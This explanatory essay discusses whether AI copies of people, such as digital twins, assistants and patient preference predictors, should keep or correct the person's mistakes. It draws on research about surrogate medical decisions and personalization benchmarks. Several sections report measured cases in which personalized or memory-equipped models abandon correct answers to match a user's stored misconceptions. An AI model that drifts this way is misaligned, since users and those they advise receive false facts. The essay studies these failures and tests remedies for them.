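
A copy that repeats a radiologist's misreadings is useful to someone studying how radiologists make errors, but dangerous to a patient whose scan it reads. Even for two copies of the same person, whether to keep a mistake depends on what people use each copy for and who is harmed when it is wrong.

### Five uses of a copy

| Use | What the user wants | Who bears the cost of an error | Keep | Correct | Flag |
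|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting or studying a person | The answer the person would give | The researcher, and anyone who relies on the result | Every mistake, as often as the person makes it | Nothing | Answers with little data behind them |
| Speaking or deciding for a person | An answer the person would stand by | Mostly the person | Values, tastes and settled opinions | Obvious slips | False beliefs that would change the decision |
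| Assisting a person | A correct answer in a form that suits them | The person, and people they advise | Style and goals | Facts | Conflicts with what the person believes |
| Automating expertise | The expert's skill | Patients, customers or defendants | Knowledge | Slips, and systematic errors that a trusted standard reveals | Cases where the copy departs from the expert |
| Producing training labels | Labels that teach the next model well | That model's users | Honest differences of view | Slips and misread instructions | Unusual labels that nobody has checked |

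Suppose an electricity company tests a leaflet about its tariffs on digital twins of its customers. If the twins can find the cheapest tariff but the real customers can't, the company will print a leaflet that doesn't work. The same concern applies to simulated students.

A twin that answers email in someone's name needs to get facts right while staying faithful to its owner's opinions. If the owner has forgotten that a meeting moved from Tuesday to Wednesday, a perfectly faithful reply will send everybody on the wrong day. But if the owner thinks the project is a waste of money, the reply should give that opinion even if the model could generate a better one.

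An assistant needs to know about the person, but it shouldn't answer as if it were that person. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds wants to get well, and repeating the belief won't help them.

For automated expertise, the table does not show that an expert's answers can depend on values as well as skill, as with the two doctors who diagnosed pneumonia at different probabilities. If a hospital uses a copy of one of these doctors for every patient, that doctor's threshold becomes hospital policy. The hospital should choose the threshold openly instead of inheriting it from whoever labelled the X-rays.

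The people harmed by a wrong training label never meet the annotator and can't see the error. Whether to correct a label depends on whether it describes the item or the annotator's own reaction to it. If a developer corrects a label, it makes sense to store the original with the new one, since another developer may want to model the annotators.

### Reasons to correct the copy

One reason to correct a mistake is that the person who made it would want it corrected. A radiologist who clicked "mild" by accident would be glad if someone changed the grade to "moderate", which is both the right answer and the one the radiologist meant. When annotators reviewed their own labels, they found enough slips like this to matter.

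But developers usually have to guess what a person would endorse, which requires a second model of the person, and that model has its own errors. Endorsement can also depend on who is asking and how, as it did when experimenters argued with people about Savage's gambles. And someone who welcomes being told about their errors may still object to a program that rewrites their letters. The premise that a person would endorse the correction is strong for slips and much weaker for beliefs they have held for years.

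Harm to other people is a better reason to correct experts. A customer who picks an expensive tariff loses their own money, but a radiologist who misreads a film harms a patient who never agreed to that risk. Correction helps the patient only if the developer has a standard more reliable than the radiologist, and a panel of colleagues may share the error. Even with a reliable standard, the harm gives the hospital a reason to act on the corrected grade, but gives no one a reason to record it as the radiologist's own.

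The remaining reason is that copying a person multiplies their mistakes. Suppose a radiologist reads 10,000 films a year and always misreads a rare kind that makes up 1% of them, or 100 films. If 200 hospitals each use a copy of the radiologist to read the same number of films, the copies will misread 20,000 a year. A second reading by another copy would repeat the error, whereas a different radiologist might catch it.

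But corrections spread in the same way. If a developer's fix turns right answers into wrong ones on 1% of films, that also happens 20,000 times. Scale therefore makes it worth checking both the expert's answers and the proposed corrections more carefully, but scale alone is not a reason to trust one over the other.

### Reasons to leave the mistakes in

People have authority over their own choices, including some bad ones. A patient who is able to decide may refuse an operation for reasons the surgeon finds poor, and a smoker may go on smoking. This authority doesn't extend to matters of fact, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, or to choices that mainly affect others. It also covers only choices the person makes, and a copy's output isn't one of them. Someone with the right to make bad decisions may not want a machine to predict those decisions and carry them out.

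The correction may also be wrong. Suppose a radiologist answers 81 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a second model changes ten of the answers. If six of the changes are right, the score rises to 83, but if only four are right, it falls to 79. Either way, ten answers no longer match the radiologist's. With trusted labels, a developer can find out whether the changes helped. There is no such check when the model corrects a preference, such as how much someone should save for retirement, because the correction may only reflect the model's values or the developer's.

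A corrected copy also misrepresents the person. Someone who receives a corrected letter will think its author knows things the author doesn't, and a researcher who studies corrected answers will underestimate how often people are wrong. This is a strong objection to silent correction, but a much weaker one if the reader can see both the person's likely answer and the correction.

### Deciding for a patient who cannot decide

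Hospitals face a difficult version of this choice when someone else has to decide for a patient who can't. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who had a cardiac arrest at home. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

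Doctors and relatives usually follow an order of standards, which Funer and Hempeler (2026) set out in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*:

1. If the patient expressed wishes about this kind of situation, those come first. Ideally they are in an advance directive, a document in which people give instructions for a time when they can't decide.
2. Otherwise, the surrogate (the person deciding for the patient) uses substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able.
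3. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values, or the patient was never able to decide, the surrogate follows the patient's best interests. This means choosing what would benefit the patient most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in the circumstances.

Substituted judgement requires fidelity, while the best interests standard is closer to correctness. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances and a moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same decision. A model of the patient could help only with the counterfactual question.

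Relatives who decide for a patient need help judging what the patient would want. A systematic review cited by Funer and Hempeler found that surrogates misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of hypothetical cases. Earp and colleagues are more pessimistic, and say surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically indicated.

An earlier proposal would have used a large survey to predict a patient's wishes from age, sex and other demographic facts. Critics objected that this would treat S as a typical young woman. Earp and colleagues instead propose a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about imaginary treatments. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they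 would want others to make the decision, and how certain they would be.

This system was hypothetical in 2024. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that another team has since built a prototype with somewhat different machine learning methods, and that it reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. That is about as accurate as the relatives were in the systematic review, although the two figures come from different studies.

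Better accuracy would not answer every objection. Funer and Hempeler argue that signing an advance directive is itself a decision, not just evidence of what a patient wants. Even if a model predicted with near certainty that S would have signed a refusal of artificial feeding, she would not actually have refused it. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, bases the value of such predictors on honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on relatives, rather than on autonomy.

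Many people seem willing to have a predictor involved. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% supported using one if they lost the ability to decide. Some who favoured it hoped to spare their families. But people can support using a predictor in general without agreeing to whatever it predicts.

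### Copying an ill-informed choice

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* that even a predictor that works perfectly would create a problem, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel in a state of health they have never experienced. The researchers expect that a successful predictor "would simply mirror these mispredictions". For example, someone's posts might consistently suggest that they would rather be dead than live with a serious spinal cord injury, yet many people with such an injury find that their lives are better than they had expected.

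The usual test of a predictor would not reveal that it had copied a person's mistake. Researchers describe a medical situation to people who can make their own decisions, ask what they would want, and compare their answers with the model's. If a healthy person answers in the mistaken belief that life with a disability would be unbearable, the model is marked correct for giving the same answer.

Old records can mislead a predictor in other ways. Refolo and colleagues report an argument that patients sometimes choose against their own values because of fear, distress, pressure from others or a poor understanding of the options. A model trained on their medical records would learn such choices as preferences. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients also change their minds about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. A perfect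 copy of these patients' earlier preferences would be out of date, even if those preferences were well informed at the time.

Earp and colleagues reply that any predictor should be compared with present practice. Relatives also rely on what the patient used to say, and if people's poor foresight ruled out the predictor, it would seem to rule out advance directives too. This fairly answers anyone who wants to keep directives and ban predictors, but it doesn't show that copying the misprediction is right. Relatives, unlike the predictor, can conclude that the patient was mistaken and turn to best interests instead. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that a predictor would take this option away, because courts have given substituted judgement priority over best interests and doctors may feel bound by a precise-looking answer.

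Substituted judgement itself leaves some room for correcting facts. It concerns what the patient would decide now if they were able to, and a patient who could decide would normally talk to a doctor first. Suppose a woman once refused a treatment because she thought it had a 50% chance of killing her, when the real risk is 2%. A doctor would have told her the real risk. What she would have chosen after that conversation is still her decision, and following it seems closer to respecting her than repeating the refusal. But this requires evidence of why she refused, which a record of the refusal alone doesn't provide.

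### What personalization does to an assistant's facts

People who use an assistant can usually speak for themselves, and they mostly want correct answers. Information about them can still make those answers worse.

In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a model answers a factual question correctly without a user's history but incorrectly with it. Their test, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions across 500 users. Half can be answered only from the user's history, and the rest are factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. They tested four common personalization methods on three small open models, and the personalized models scored between 8.8% and 40.4% on the factual questions.

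These scores come from a benchmark built to study this failure, so they don't tell us how often personalization misleads ordinary users. They are more useful for comparing remedies. Sun and colleagues' remedy changes the model's internal activity while it answers:

1. Find the layer of the network where the user's history most disturbs the model's predictions.
2. Train a simple classifier on that layer to estimate the probability *p* that the history is distorting a factual answer. The training examples include questions that the history spoiled and questions that needed it.
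3. If *p* is above a threshold, subtract the history's effect from the layer. If *p* is below it, add γ(*p* − 0.5)*s*, where *s* is a direction that leads from personal answers towards factual ones and γ sets the strength. When *p* is under 0.5 this number is negative, so the history gains influence.

They compared this mixed method with the subtraction alone and with the gentler adjustment alone. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the personalization method added a user profile to the prompt.

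| Remedy | Personal questions right | Factual questions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Subtraction only | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Gentle adjustment only | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The mixed method recovered most of the lost facts while barely worsening personal answers. However, every question in the benchmark is either personal or factual, so the classifier may have learned mainly to tell the two types apart. Real questions are often both, as when someone asks which diet would suit them. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't normally give to outsiders.

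Errors of this kind might spread to users. Sun and colleagues had small language models play users who learned facts from larger models. Those taught by personalized models were 10.5% less accurate on average, and the remedy recovered 7.0%. Nobody has shown the same effect in people, who might be better or worse than a small model at noticing a bad answer.

Adapting to a user can introduce factual errors even when the user holds no false belief. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, gave fourteen models multiple-choice questions together with a harmless preference, such as a wish for short answers. They measured the breakage rate, the share of questions a model got right without the preference and wrong with it. It was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and 26% for Mistral 7B. A preference for brevity sometimes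 made models skip reasoning steps they needed. The breakage rate leaves out questions where the preference turned a wrong answer into a right one, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less.

Stored beliefs have a more direct effect. Many assistants now save short notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception in one conversation, then later asked the model a question where that misconception would mislead it. They measured how often the model switched from the right answer, which it had given without any history, to the one that matched the misconception. When GPT-5.2 could see the whole earlier conversation, it switched on 1.1% of science questions and 5.7% of moral questions. With three commercial memory systems, the rates were 2.6–3.7% and 18.1–41.2%.

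The main cause seems to be that the memory system tended to save the user's claim without the assistant's reply, which had often explained why the user was wrong. When the researchers replaced one system's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation, switching on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. The model's ability to recall other facts from long conversations didn't get worse.

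### Two answers instead of one

The most direct way to serve both aims is to output what the person would say and what is probably correct separately. For one film, a screen might show that this radiologist would write "mild" and that the best estimate is "moderate". Someone studying the radiologist would use the first answer. The patient's doctor would use the second, and could look more closely at films where the two answers differ. The second output needs its own source of evidence, such as trusted labels.

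An assistant can separate correctness from fidelity by working in stages. Okite and colleagues propose having one model answer the question without seeing the user's preferences and another adapt the answer to suit them. With this method, the share of responses that were wrong or ignored a relevant preference fell from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral 8x7B. Some failures remain, perhaps because the second model can still introduce errors when it rewrites a correct answer.

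For incapacitated patients, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) proposes an alternative to fine-tuning a model. A system would search a patient's messages and records for relevant statements and display them word for word, with the date, source and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. Relatives and doctors would then draw the inferences, deciding how much each statement counts. They might discount a remark that the patient made as a joke or twenty years ago. Fine-tuning would strip out the dates and context they need to do this.

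Marchegiani objects that people don't need the P4 to read a relevant statement in a patient's records, and that without such a statement, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and sound just as confident. This may be too simple, since Earp and colleagues hope that a model could find consistent values across many remarks, none of which would settle the question alone. That is a real possibility, and relatives may not have time to read hundreds of remarks. But they couldn't tell from the P4's answer whether it had found such a pattern or fallen back on what most people think.

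### Asking the person

The simplest way to find out whether someone endorses a correction is to ask. In the memory experiments by Bensal and colleagues, the assistant sometimes challenged the user's misconception. When the user stuck to it, one memory system later misled the model on 42.1% of the moral questions, compared with 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. Recording a confirmed correction can therefore make later answers both more faithful to the person and more correct.

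Having a patient confirm a prediction could also turn it into a choice. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still able to decide. The person would then approve or change each answer, perhaps with their family. This answers much of Funer and Hempeler's objection, because the signed directive would express a decision. Reviewing the draft would also let a doctor point out a false belief before it does harm. The P4 project seems to have moved in this direction, since NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to people by taking them through different scenarios.

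People may approve a draft without reading it, or accept a confident correction that is wrong. If a developer asks users about every small discrepancy, users will soon click "yes" out of habit. It seems better to ask only about errors that would change an important decision, and to show the person's original answer next to the proposed one.

### Correcting facts and leaving values alone

If asking is impractical, a developer can try to correct only factual beliefs. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of rule on assistants with stored memories. It includes questions that call for an objective answer even though the user's stored beliefs favour a particular one. The median failure rate for 18 models was over 97%, but this greatly exaggerates the everyday problem, because the researchers searched for examples that caused failures and counted a model as failing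 if any of its three attempts was bad.

One attempted fix was to insert only memories whose wording was sufficiently similar to the question. With a strict enough filter, failures on these questions fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter excluded almost everything about the user. A better compromise was a prompt telling the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as facts.

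Any such rule has to classify moral beliefs. The instructions for PersistBench's automatic judge, reproduced in *Memadapter* (2026), allow an assistant to adapt its style, tone and format to the user, but count adapting "facts, morals, or epistemic truth" as a failure. Bensal and colleagues also treat a switch to the user's moral view as an error. This is reasonable for their test because they chose moral questions on which most people agree. It would be much less reasonable when a vegetarian asks what to serve at a wedding. A twin that speaks for someone would also misrepresent them if it replaced their moral views with popular ones.

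Some wishes depend on both factual beliefs and values, as with the person who would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury. The wish rests partly on a forecast of what that life would be like, which may be wrong. It probably also reflects how much the person values independence. To correct the forecast and preserve the value, a model would have to determine how much each contributes, which it can't do from a few social media posts.

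Researchers can partly test the forecast. *Are preferences over health states informed?*, a pilot study, compared what the public expected of various health problems with what patients experienced. The two didn't always match, especially when people compared anxiety or depression with other problems. The public's preferences may therefore rest partly on false beliefs. But researchers can't infer what someone would prefer without a belief just from knowing that it is false. A person who learns that anxiety is harder to live with than they thought might still care more about being able to walk.

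Even a full conversation might not separate the two. The person might withdraw the wish on hearing that many people adapt to a spinal cord injury. They might also answer that they don't want to become someone who is content to depend on others. Their future contentment is then a fact, but more data about how patients feel can't settle whether it counts in favour of treatment, because that depends on whether the standards they held before the injury or after it should apply.

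A model could still show the person's own words and, separately, what is known about life after such an injury. Surrogates would then see that the wish may rest on a mistaken forecast, without the model inventing a different preference for the person. If the patient recovers enough to communicate, *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* gives their present account priority over any preference a model has inferred from the past.
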